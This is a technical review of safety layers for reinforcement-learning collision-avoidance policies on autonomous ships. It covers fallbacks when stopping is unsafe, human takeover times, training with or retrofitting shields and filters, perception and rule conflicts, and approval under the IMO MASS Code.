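One collision-avoidance system has a mid-level planner that improves a trajectory step by step and may fail to find a solution. Its short-term planner compares a limited number of manoeuvres, which makes it more robust. The short-term planner can also manoeuvre when the ship is the stand-on vessel and the other vessel comes too close, whereas the mid-level planner holds course. The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios. It contains no learned component, but a learned policy could replace the mid-level planner, with the short-term planner as its fallback.

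Patil and colleagues developed a more recent candidate with the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society. Their planner searches for the velocity closest to the desired one that avoids other ships, follows the COLREGs and keeps out of shallow water. It enlarges the set of velocities it treats as dangerous to allow for sensor errors, and represents shallow areas as groups of circles so that it can handle them like other obstacles. Patil and colleagues tested it in simulated encounters with several vessels.

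If no velocity meets all the constraints, the planner orders the ship to stop. This is a weak last resort because zero is also a velocity, so stopping must break at least one constraint. A stopped ship might still be safe, since the constraints rule out more than actual collisions, but the calculation does not show that it is. The ship also needs time to slow down, and it may pass through other forbidden velocities as it does.

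### Why stopping is not always safe

A minimum risk condition is the state a ship is brought to when it can no longer operate normally. For a car, this might be a stop at the side of the road. Krasowski and Althoff note that research on autonomous driving and air traffic relies on states that remain safe indefinitely, but the COLREGs define none for ships.

In a traffic lane, stopping can create a new danger. Suppose a 175-metre ship moving at 8 metres per second slows steadily and stops within 15 lengths, or 2,625 metres. This takes about 11 minutes, during which a ship following at a constant 8 metres per second would travel twice as far. If the second ship started one nautical mile (1,852 metres) behind and held its course, it would hit the first before the first had stopped. The second ship's crew should see this and steer clear, but every ship behind them must do the same, perhaps with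 little room on either side.

The rudder also has almost no effect on a stopped ship, so wind and current can carry the ship out of its lane or into oncoming traffic. At half a metre per second, it would drift 900 metres in half an hour. Anchoring would hold it in place, but the COLREGs require ships to avoid anchoring in traffic separation schemes and narrow channels when possible.

The best choice therefore depends on the waters:

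| Waters | Main problem with stopping | Fallback that may work better |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean with little traffic | The ship drifts, but has plenty of room | Stopping or slowing is often acceptable |
| Traffic lane | Following ships must avoid it | Continue with the traffic under a simpler planner, then leave the lane |
| Narrow channel | The ship may run aground or block the channel | Continue slowly to wider water |
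| Close to a shore with the wind blowing towards it | The ship drifts ashore | Hold position under power, or anchor if the depth and seabed allow |
| Short ferry crossing | Current may carry the ferry away | Hold position with thrusters or return to the quay |

The right fallback also depends on what has failed. A ship without an engine cannot continue to wider water, and one without working sensors may be unable to follow a lane safely. The system therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to choose among them. ASTM suggests choosing the one with the lowest-risk outcome. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) describes a model that estimates the probability and severity of accidents at any point in the operating area and combines them into a single risk index. The model was designed for planning routes, but a ship could use a similar one to compare stopping where it is with continuing to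 a safer place.

### How quickly a person can take over

ASTM allows a human to act as a recovery function, and many designs for autonomous ships rely on a remote operator. Murray and colleagues warn that operators cannot be expected to stay alert enough during long periods of automatic operation to notice a problem themselves. The system must alert them in time, and if they cannot take over, it must bring the ship to a minimum risk condition.

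In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) used a simulator to test 32 people, some trained navigators and others video gamers. Each participant watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over.

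Participants performed worse when they had 20 seconds available rather than 60, when they had three vessels to watch, and when they had no decision support system. Longer monitoring bored them more but affected their performance only slightly. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The results suggest that the 20-second transfer in the earlier example would leave a person little time, even one already at the controls.

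Someone elsewhere on the ship needs much longer. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. In their most stressful experiences, they had about 8 minutes and used about 3 to get ready to act.

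These figures come from memory and a small sample, and they include the time to walk to the bridge. A remote operator wouldn't have to make that walk but would miss the briefing from the officer on watch. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated that briefing as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge alarms as effective.

The time needed to transfer control has a large effect on the last safe range. With the other figures from the earlier example unchanged, the ranges are:

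| Transfer of control | Last safe range |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2,600 m |
| 60 seconds | 3,000 m |
| 2.9 minutes, the captains' average in an emergency | 4,140 m |
| 10 minutes, their longest estimate in an emergency | 8,400 m |

Car drivers react much faster. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average reaction time of about 2.7 seconds. But a driver is already at the wheel and can see the road, so that figure is little help in estimating how long a remote operator needs to understand an encounter between several ships.

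Better displays might help operators take over faster. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes a screen that appears automatically during an alarm and shows operators what they need to catch up quickly. It also proposes running a copy of the ship's control system ashore so operators can follow events during short breaks in communication. Lack of practice is another problem. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that operators who seldom need to intervene will lose their skills and their feel for the ship.

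A remote operator also cannot help if the connection fails. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson studied this in an exercise on an uncrewed passenger ferry. The exercise combined a loss of contact with the shore, a person overboard, a fire and an evacuation. They observed problems with coordination, communication and situational awareness.

An automatic fallback therefore has to be able to act before the operator does. In one of the aviation standard's examples, an automatic recovery function responds if a machine-learning autopilot misbehaves, and the pilot is the second backup. On a ship, a planner could likewise start the avoidance manoeuvre while the operator is still working out what has happened.

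## Should the policy be trained with its safety layer or fitted with one afterwards?

A developer can run the safety layer during training, or train the policy alone and add the layer later. The choice affects what the policy learns, because the layer changes which states the policy visits and which rewards it receives. A shield that makes a ship finish a give-way turn takes it to positions that an unshielded policy seldom reaches. If a filter prevents every collision, the policy never receives the collision penalty.

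### Adding the shield after training

Krasowski and Althoff trained some policies with their temporal-logic shield, which lets a policy choose only manoeuvres that comply with the formalised collision rules. They trained others without it, then switched it on and ran the same test encounters again.

| Reward for obeying the rules | Shield | Goal reached, constructed | Emergency control, constructed | Goal reached, recorded | Emergency control, recorded |
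|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Never | 86.8% | none | 83.1% | none |
| No | Added after training | 44.0% | 10.1% of steps | 78.3% | 2.4% of steps |
| Yes | Never | 90.7% | none | 84.7% | none |
| Yes | Added after training | 47.6% | 10.0% of steps | 82.4% | 1.8% of steps |
| Yes | In training and testing | 86.3% | 6.2% of steps | 78.2% | 3.0% of steps |

With the shield on, no policy collided or broke a formalised rule, whether it had been trained with the shield or fitted with it afterwards. But on the constructed encounters, the policies trained with the rule reward reached the goal only about half as often once the researchers added the shield.

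Krasowski and Althoff think the likely cause is distribution shift, meaning that the shield takes the ship into states the policy rarely or never explored in training. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a ship moving at 8 metres per second turns at 0.012 radians per second for 40 seconds, then runs straight for another 40. It ends up more than 200 metres to one side of its old course, heading about 27 degrees away from it. The goal area is only 60 metres wide, so the policy has to line the ship up again from an unfamiliar position.

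Masking may add to the problem. Training without a mask teaches a policy which action is best, but does less to correct its ranking of the others. When the shield removes the policy's first choice, the policy has to use that ranking.

The retrofitted policies also spent more time under emergency control, about 70 seconds per episode compared with 40 for the policies trained with the shield. This matters for safety as well as efficiency, because the emergency controller is unverified. Familiarity with the shield may not explain the whole difference, because the reward function deducts half a point whenever the emergency controller is in use, and only the policies trained with the shield were subject to that deduction.

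### Why recorded traffic hid the problem

On the recorded encounters, adding the shield after training lowered the goal-reaching rate of the policies with the rule reward by only 2.3 percentage points. With the shield added, they reached the goal slightly more often than the policies trained with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Krasowski and Althoff conclude that the recorded encounters were less critical and therefore easier for policies trained without the shield. The retrofitted policies needed emergency control about five times as often in the constructed encounters as in the recorded ones, which supports this conclusion.

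A developer who tested only on recorded traffic would have concluded that retrofitting the safety layer barely affects performance. A test set therefore needs many encounters in which the layer has to act, and developers should report the results for those encounters separately. Otherwise, many easy passages can hide poor performance in the few situations that the layer is meant to handle. Recorded traffic is still useful for estimating how often those situations arise.

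### Chattering and slower learning

A filter added after training can also cause chattering, because the policy keeps outputting a command that breaks a constraint and the filter keeps correcting it.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied this question using a predictive safety filter on a small Crazyflie drone. A policy trained without the filter followed its reference path poorly once the filter was on. Training with the filter, and penalizing the policy when the filter corrected it, made the drone fly more smoothly and follow the path better. The researchers also started training episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. With all these changes, the policy learned from less experience and violated no constraints during training.

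Vaaler and colleagues saw a similar benefit in their ship simulations. With fixed obstacles, the unfiltered policy crashed in about 40 per cent of episodes during the first 200,000 training steps, while the filtered one never crashed. The filtered policy's early episodes therefore lasted longer, and it could meet several dangerous situations in a single episode.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with a safety filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety constraints. This addresses the usual objection that a safety layer restricts exploration and so limits how good the policy can become. The proof concerns the best achievable policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. A filter that blocks harmless commands can also rule out good routes.

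### How a policy comes to rely on its filter

Suppose a simulated ship is heading for a rock and the filter always steers it clear. The policy can propose full speed ahead and still collect its reward for progress along the route. Unless the reward discourages such proposals, training gives the policy little incentive to learn to avoid the rock without the filter.

Vaaler and colleagues measured how much policies rely on the safety filter. They trained policies for a million steps with the filter on, using different combinations of penalties, then switched it off and tested each type of policy in 100 random environments with fixed obstacles.

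| Penalties during training | Episodes without a collision, filter off |
|---|---|
| Collision risk and corrections | 99% |
| Collision risk only | 99% |
| Corrections only | 94% |
| Neither | 23% |

The policy trained without either penalty had learned very little about avoiding obstacles, although it would have looked safe in any test with the filter on. The correction penalty alone removed most of the policy's reliance on the filter. The gap between 94 and 99 per cent is small enough to be due to chance, but Vaaler and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The collision-risk penalty comes directly from the LiDAR measurements, whereas the correction penalty applies only when the filter acts, which is usually when a collision is imminent.

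Their correction penalty is

r = −γ ( |F − F_filter| / F_max + |T − T_filter| / T_max )

Here F and T are the thrust and turning moment that the policy outputs, F_filter and T_filter are the corrected values, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy outputs full thrust straight ahead and the filter adds the maximum turning moment, the policy loses γ points. If the filter halves the thrust instead, the policy loses half as much. But the filter's own objective penalizes turning far less than slowing down, so the filter favors the correction that brings the policy the larger penalty.

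Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a policy's reliance on the filter is not a problem if the filter is always on in operation. On a ship, this argument depends on how reliable the filter is, and the one that Vaaler and colleagues built did not prevent every collision. A policy that avoids obstacles by itself is a backup when the filter fails, though the test with fixed obstacles doesn't show how well such a policy would cope with moving ships.

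### Why the size of the correction matters

A correction penalty also solves a learning problem called action aliasing, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When a filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, several unsafe actions can become the same safe action and so earn the same reward.

Suppose a filter currently accepts only 10 degrees or more of starboard rudder. The policy might propose no rudder, 10 degrees to port or 30 degrees to port. The filter turns all three into 10 degrees to starboard, so the ship moves the same way each time. The learning algorithm then has no evidence that the first proposal was closer to a safe command than the third.

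A penalty that grows with the correction helps to rank these three proposals, whereas a fixed penalty for every correction is the same for all of them. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the correction, the corrections of 10, 20 and 40 degrees give penalties in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16. The policy can then improve step by step until the filter no longer needs to intervene.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training:

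- In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it out of sight, and the learning algorithm sees only the result. The algorithm itself needs no changes.
- In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the corrected action, and uses this to update the network.

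The best achievable performance is provably the same whether the safety filter is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. For some algorithms that select actions randomly, even the training updates are identical. The two approaches differ for algorithms that learn a deterministic policy. When the filter is part of the policy, a small change to a proposed action straight towards or away from the safe set does not alter the corrected action, so the update contains no information in that direction. When the filter is part of the environment, this information is lost only if the algorithm estimates each action's value accurately, so errors in the estimate can help learning continue.

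The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a point navigating around obstacles. With deterministic policies and no penalties, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better than building it into the policy, which failed to converge in several runs. With suitable penalties, building the filter into the policy worked as well or better, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

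With random action selection, however, penalties slightly reduced performance in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. A strong correction penalty might likewise make a ship's policy too cautious in a narrow channel, so developers need to tune the penalty.

The theory only partly applies to ships. The proofs do not cover proximal policy optimisation, which Krasowski and Althoff used, as did Vaaler and colleagues. They also assume that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. A ship with a rock dead ahead may be able to avoid it by turning hard to port or hard to starboard, but the average of those two turns is straight ahead, into the rock.

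### Building a barrier around a finished policy

A developer who adds the layer afterwards can at least study the finished policy first. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) do this in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. Their method has four steps:

1. During training, record the sensor readings and actions that lead to collisions.
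2. After training, define a range of similar readings around each one and state what the policy must not do there. Near a shore on the left, for example, it must not turn left.
3. Search each range for regions where the network breaks this requirement. The search is probabilistic, because an exact check of a large network takes too long and gives only a yes or no, without showing how much of the range is unsafe.
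4. Remove those regions from the safe set, and use a control barrier function to keep the vehicle away from them and from any obstacles its sensors detect.

*Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (2025) tests the method on a simulated aquatic drone with two thrusters, with drift, sensor noise and other disturbances. One of the three policies was trained with no penalty for collisions, one with a small penalty, and one with a constraint intended to eliminate collisions.

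| Training method | Reached the goal, without barrier | Reached the goal, with barrier | Collided, without barrier | Collided, with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Small collision penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Collision constraint | 84.0% | 94.0% | Under 1% | 0% |

Here the retrofitted layer helped the policies reach their goals, whereas the shield made the goals much harder to reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that the policies sometimes got stuck, even in open water, and that the barrier's corrections got them moving again. The barrier also only has to adjust the drone's speed and turning rate near an obstacle, while the shield can commit a ship to a large turn lasting several minutes. A retrofit probably interferes more with reaching the goal the further it takes the vessel from the routes the policy learned.

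There were no collisions in the experiments, but the mathematics behind the barrier has a gap. In the barrier formula, the required distance from an obstacle depends on the vehicle's distance from an unsafe region, but the derivation treats the required distance as constant, so the condition doesn't prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set. The physical trial used a small wheeled robot indoors, where the barrier reduced collisions from about 25 per cent to none. Marzari and colleagues leave changing environments, which would include ship traffic, to future work.

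### Consequences for approval

Retrofitting lets one company develop and test the policy and another the safety layer. But parts that work well separately may not work well together. Krasowski and Althoff's policies and shield each worked well alone, yet the policies reached the goal in less than half of the constructed encounters when retrofitted with the shield. An approval body would therefore need tests of the exact combination that will go on the ship.

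Training with the layer avoids much of this loss but ties the policy to one version of the layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, describes using the same filter in training and operation as critical to its method. If an inspector asked for a larger safety distance after training, the ship's policy would be running with a filter it was not trained with. The developer would have to test the two together again and perhaps retrain the policy. Switching the layer off in simulation would also show how far the policy relies on it.

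Whether the policy was trained with its safety layer or fitted with one afterwards, retraining it makes much of the evidence out of date. A proof that holds for any network, such as the one for the temporal-logic shield, remains valid. But the developer has to repeat the tests of the policy with and without the safety layer, and redo any map of the policy's unsafe regions, because those results describe the old network.

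## When can a ship with a working safety layer still collide or break the rules?

The proofs behind shields and filters depend on a list of nearby ships and a prediction of how they will move. If either is wrong, the ship can collide even when the software runs as designed. A ship can also stay clear of other ships and still break the COLREGs, because the rules sometimes impose two incompatible duties and because they require action long before a collision is close.

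### Wrong positions and missing boats

In the earlier head-on example, a barrier filter keeps two ships at least 500 metres apart. If the tracking software places the other ship 300 metres too far away, the filter will let the true distance fall to 200 metres. A small boat that the radar misses is a worse problem, because the filter may turn the ship towards it to avoid another vessel.

The usual remedy for position errors is a wider margin. A Kalman filter outputs a covariance with each position, which describes how large the error is likely to be. But the covariance depends on the sensor noise that engineers assumed in advance. If rain or waves make the measurements much noisier than assumed, the covariance can stay small while the real errors grow.

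Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, try to detect this overconfidence. Their method compares the covariance the tracker reports, P_f, with a second estimate, P_m, based on how far the measurements differ from the tracker's predictions. It then calculates a trust factor:

t = 1 / (1 + ‖P_f − P_m‖)

The factor is 1 when the two estimates agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. During training, the factor scales each sample's influence on the critic (the network that estimates future reward), so samples from unreliable tracks count for less.

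The safety filter uses a combined covariance at least as large as either estimate. Its barrier starts from a velocity obstacle, which is shaped like a cone, and widens the cone to allow for tracking errors. If d is the distance to the other boat, R the safety radius, and e₁ and e₂ the largest credible errors along and across the line between the boats, the cone's half-angle is

arctan(e₂ / (d − e₁)) + arcsin(R / (d − e₁))

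For the study's radius of 2.2 metres and a boat 10 metres away, the cone's half-angle is about 13 degrees with perfect tracking and 20 degrees with one-metre errors. In a crowd, wide cones can rule out almost every velocity. The barrier therefore permits some velocities inside the cone if the boat still has room to brake or turn away.

The researchers trained the policy in a simulated area 32 metres square, with three to six other boats. All the boats were two metres long. In the tracking test, measurements arrived two seconds late for a period of three seconds, with typical errors ten times larger than the tracker assumed. Judging by the computing times, the researchers ran the policies in this test without the safety filter.

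Policies trained with the trust factor reached the goal in 91.4 per cent of episodes and collided in 8.5 per cent, compared with 79.7 and 20.2 per cent for ordinary proximal policy optimisation. Much of the gain may come from a critic that estimates the noise in its training targets, since policies with such a critic but no trust factor reached the goal in 86.1 per cent of episodes. The difference between 86.1 and 91.4 per cent was not statistically significant with five training runs per method.

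A second test, with three to ten other boats, compared safety filters on the same type of policy. The policy succeeded in 83.6 per cent of runs without a filter, 88.0 per cent with an existing filter based on velocity obstacles, and 93.6 per cent with the new filter. With ten other boats, it succeeded in 68.5 per cent of runs with the existing filter and 82.0 per cent with the new one.

Even with the better filter, nearly one run in five failed in the densest traffic. That traffic was extreme, equivalent to ten other ships in a square 2.8 kilometres wide when scaled up to 175-metre ships. But the proof of safety covers only one other boat, moving at constant velocity, and assumes that a permitted command always exists. With several boats, the filter can use a slack variable to relax its constraints, which removes the guarantee. The study also assumes that the boat knows its own position exactly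 and tracks every other boat, so the method helps when another boat is tracked poorly, but not when it isn't tracked at all.

### When the policy and the safety layer share sensors

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice in one encounter in 100, and its safety layer fails to correct such a choice one time in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both would happen in one encounter in 100,000. But if the policy and the safety layer use the same tracker, and it misses the other boat in one encounter in 1,000, neither can react to that boat. Both then fail in about one encounter in 1,000, which is about a hundred times as often.

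*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in learned systems that both predict the future and choose or score actions. Errors in the shared data can make a bad action look safe to the component meant to check it.

Separate sensors help here, as they do for a fallback controller, especially if the safety layer treats a vessel as real whenever either set of sensors reports it. However, this rule also produces more false targets, and so more unnecessary manoeuvres. Different types of sensor can still fail together, as when fog obscures the view of both a camera and a LiDAR, and a boat without a transmitter does not appear on AIS.

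### Correcting what the policy sees

A safety layer can also give the policy a more cautious picture of the traffic and let it choose the action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compared this approach with action filtering on simulated delivery drones. About 65 drones per episode flew along crossing and merging routes, and a policy trained with accurate satellite positions controlled whether each one slowed down, held its speed or sped up.

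In the tests, an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres per coordinate and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, so that dangerous encounters looked safe. Both safety layers first calculated the most dangerous traffic consistent with an assumed error. The action filter then applied a control barrier function to the policy's command. The observation filter instead gave the policy this worst-case traffic as input and used whatever command the policy returned.

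The action filter brought no measurable improvement. The observation filter cut near mid-air collisions, in which two drones come within 100 metres of each other, by about 90 per cent:

| Strength of the interference (0 to 1) | Near-collisions per episode, unfiltered | Near-collisions per episode, observations corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
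| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the action filter's failure to a mismatch in time horizons. The barrier checks only one second ahead, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, so overriding a single step can spoil the whole sequence. The filter almost always had a permitted action available, so a lack of options does not explain the failure. At its most cautious setting, it replaced nearly every command when the interference was weak, and it still did not improve safety.

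The observation filter has drawbacks too. With accurate positions, near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, because the policy was reacting to dangers that did not exist. If the designer assumed too small an error, most of the benefit disappeared. The method also provides no safety certificate of its own, because safety depends on how the policy responds. Zongo and Wei say action filtering does provide one, but its assumptions evidently did not hold in these simulations, where drones still came too close. One likely reason is that the action filter assumed the other drones would hold their speed for the next second, while they were all adjusting it.

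The result is evidence against short-sighted barriers more than against action filters in general. A ship's predictive filter predicts minutes ahead and can steer, whereas these drones could only change speed. Correcting observations could also change which rule applies at sea. Moving another ship's apparent position sideways by 84 metres, the largest shift at the study's preferred setting, changes its bearing by almost five degrees at a range of one kilometre, which could turn a head-on encounter into a crossing.

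### What the other ships will do

Even with perfect tracking, a safety layer has to predict how the other ships will move. The designs described so far rely on different assumptions:

| Assumption about the other ship | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It will hold its course and speed | The predictive filter | Fails when the other ship manoeuvres |
| It will follow the COLREGs | The shield's stand-on state | Fails when the other crew breaks a rule |
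| It may do anything within set limits | The shield's emergency test | Can rule out all the water in dense traffic |

The first two assumptions often lead to the same prediction, because a stand-on ship must hold its course. The predictions differ when ships meet head-on, because both should then turn to starboard. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the other ship will go straight, so their ship turns further than it would need to if the other ship also turned. However, assuming constant velocity is not always cautious, as the collision at Agdenes showed.

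It is risky for a safety layer to assume that other ships will follow the rules. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites a fault-tree analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREGs violations were the largest contributing factor. The analysis covers only collisions, so it does not show that most crews break the rules, but collisions are what a safety layer is meant to prevent.

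Assuming the worst about other ships' movements avoids this problem but can leave a ship with no acceptable path. Suppose the own ship is crossing an area where other ships are arranged in a square grid, 900 metres apart, all heading the same way at 6 metres per second. Under the limits in the shield's emergency test, each of them could be up to 729 metres from its predicted position after three minutes, or slightly less in the forward direction. No point in the grid is more than about 640 metres from the nearest ship's predicted position, so by then every point is within reach of at least one ship. A filter that required a path clear of everywhere the other ships could reach would reject every command, including an order to stop.

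Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (*Staying on Spec*, 2026) tested a compromise that predicts a set of likely movements instead of every possible one. They measured wave and water forces in about 100 runs with a model ship and used the measurements to simulate thousands of possible tracks. The resulting sets contain at least 95 per cent of the tracks the simulation can produce over the next 2.5 seconds.

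A one-metre model tug then met a 2.6-metre model drillship in a test tank. The tug made the same turn to starboard whenever its monitor detected an encounter, so only the method of detection differed. Each method faced 40 encounters, half with the ships nearly head-on or crossing in waves and the rest in still water, though the exact mix varied:

| Method of detection | Collisions in 40 encounters | Collisions in head-on encounters with waves |
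|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| One predicted track | 5 | 3 of 8 |
| Set of likely tracks | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Using a set of predicted tracks appears safer than using a single one, but the numbers are too small to distinguish it from the simple time-based method. The tests also used almost perfect positions from a motion-capture system and only one other ship. Under the compromise, a few per cent of movements may still fall outside the predicted set.

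### Three ships and two duties

In the earlier crossing example, the own ship steams north at 8 metres per second, and the shield requires it to turn to starboard for the crossing ship after about 80 seconds. Adding a third ship to this example creates a conflict between the rules.

Now suppose a third ship, starting 1,200 metres astern and 300 metres to starboard, is overtaking at 11 metres per second. It would pass 300 metres away, which the shield counts as a collision course for a 175-metre ship, so the own ship must hold its course and speed. But if the own ship makes the 27-degree turn required for the crossing ship, it will cross the overtaking ship's path about 600 metres ahead of that ship.

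The shield's stand-on and give-way states have no permitted action in common, so if both applied at once, the mask would block every action.

Better software cannot solve this, because a proof of compliance must show that the ship's behaviour satisfies both formulas, and no behaviour can do so here. The COLREGs do not rank the two duties, and their exception for immediate danger hardly applies while the crossing ship is more than four kilometres away. A designer can rank one duty above the other, but the proof then shows compliance only with the designer's ranking. Krasowski and Althoff therefore call for work on extending the COLREGs to larger encounters.

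Lercher and colleagues try to make such conflicts auditable. Their planner puts collision avoidance first and leaves the give-way and stand-on duties unranked, as the COLREGs do. Ships exchange proposed trajectories and agree on a combination in which no ship could do better by changing only its own trajectory. An audit then checks, for every broken rule, whether the ship could have followed it without doing worse on collision avoidance or another duty.

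In the researchers' version of the three-ship conflict, the ships met every give-way duty but broke two stand-on duties. In another encounter, three ships formed a triangle in which each had to give way to one neighbour and hold course for the other. All three turned to starboard, which broke their stand-on duties. The audit found that every violation in the seven encounters tested was unavoidable in this sense, given the available trajectories.

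When the researchers considered only legal duties, they found 102 stable combinations of trajectories for the triangle. Two ships could therefore each follow a lawful plan and still expect different things of each other. The method needs ships to communicate to prevent this, and a fishing boat without the software could not take part. The ships also had to choose complete trajectories before the encounter began, and the largest four-ship case required a search through about 165,000 combinations.

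Lercher and colleagues note that many systems already rank giving way above standing on. If regulators adopted that ranking, a shield could use it, but its designer would still have to prove that a permitted manoeuvre always exists.

### Acting too late

A filter that changes commands as little as possible may not act until the last moment at which it can still keep the ships far enough apart. In the two-ship crossing example, an immediate 30-degree turn after 400 seconds would still keep the ships about 550 metres apart. A filter with a 500-metre limit and a model that allows instant turns could therefore let the policy hold its course until the ships were about one kilometre apart. The shield would have required the ship to give way more than five minutes earlier, at 4,200 metres.

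Acting this late would break the COLREGs and can also mislead the stand-on crew. If the other ship does nothing for several minutes, they may reasonably decide that it is failing to give way and manoeuvre themselves. The filter's constant-velocity prediction is then wrong when little room is left to correct for it.

A filter that acts late can also be left with no permitted correction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations with ten boats, the existing barrier could find none after 2.7 seconds, and the boat collided 1.2 seconds later. The new barrier began correcting the course at 0.1 seconds, and the boat passed safely.

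The simplest remedy is to make the safety layer intervene earlier, for example by using a smaller α in a barrier filter or a larger safety distance. In simulations by Dietrich and colleagues, when the time horizon of the collision test was doubled from 10 to 20 seconds, the evasive turn began on average 4.0 seconds into the run instead of 6.8.

Thresholds that make the filter act earlier cause more unnecessary manoeuvres. If passing distances are evenly spread, raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 metres doubles the number of ships the filter has to avoid. Predictions are also less accurate further ahead. For a ship moving at 6 metres per second, a three-degree error in its measured course shifts its predicted position by about 30 metres after 100 seconds, but by nearly 160 metres after 500 seconds. Some of the encounters that trigger an early turn would have ended safely without one.

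A rule-aware layer can be more selective, because it acts early only when the ship has a duty to give way. The shield's formulas, like those Müller and colleagues use for training, also filter out brief alarms, because the duty begins only if the encounter persists. With the shield, test episodes were 19 per cent longer, although some of the extra time went on emergency manoeuvres and detours that the policy chose itself.

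A gentler approach is to adjust the policy's command towards the right manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues' filter adds some starboard turn to the command before applying its barrier, in head-on encounters and in crossings where the boat must give way. The added turn grows smoothly as the encounter becomes more serious. The filter prevented many collisions, but the share of encounters handled correctly under the rules, with a timely and substantial manoeuvre on the proper side, rose only from 49.0 to 52.3 per cent.

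Separating the two tasks may work better. When Paine and colleagues added a COLREGs module that acted before their barrier filter, near misses and detours fell sharply. Acting early therefore need not lengthen a voyage, because a modest early turn can replace a long detour later.

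## Who approves an autonomous navigation system, and by what process?

An autonomous ship needs the approval of its flag state, although a classification society often does most of the technical checking. Since 1 July 2026, both have been able to work from the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The flag state approves the whole ship, including its software, crew, shore staff and procedures, so a learned policy and its safety layer are only part of what an applicant has to justify.

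### Who does what

The IMO writes international rules but does not inspect or certify ships. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), which is printed in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The resolution invites governments to apply the Code but does not oblige them to.

The flag state, which the Code calls the Administration, issues a MASS Safety Certificate for the ship. If people ashore operate some of the ship's functions, their remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The flag state can delegate this work to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society. If the ship moves to another flag, its certificate lapses, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies before issuing another.

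A classification society can class a ship under its own rules for the owner and, separately, check the ship against international rules for the flag state. A ship classed under the society's rules may still lack approval under the international ones.

Coastal states control entry to their ports and have some powers over ships in their waters. According to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. The adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with the Code, but allows for additional safety measures within each country's jurisdiction. A certificate from the flag state therefore does not guarantee that an autonomous ship will be allowed to use its navigation system in every port.

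### Kinds of approval

Companies often announce an "approval" without explaining which kind they have received. The common kinds differ in what the issuer examined:

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | The issuer reviewed an early concept and found no obvious obstacle to approval | Whether the finished system works |
| Type approval | A product design passed the checks in a stated standard | Whether the product suits a particular ship and works with its other equipment |
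| Statement of compliance | The issuer checked a named item against named requirements | Anything outside those requirements |
| Class notation | A particular ship meets a particular set of the society's rules | Whether the flag state and coastal states accept its operation |
| MASS Safety Certificate | The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, found that the ship complies with the relevant parts of the Code | Permission to operate outside the limits recorded with the certificate |

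A developer might get approval in principle for a shield using design documents and simulation results. Type approval would require tests of a defined product. But a type-approved shield could still be wrong for a ship that turns more slowly than the one it models, so someone would have to check the installation on that ship.

### What the MASS Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage. The resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ferries, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

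The Code supplements the existing rules. A flag state uses it where it considers compliance with those rules impracticable or insufficient. Most of the Code's provisions use "should" because it is voluntary, but a flag state can make them conditions of its own approval.

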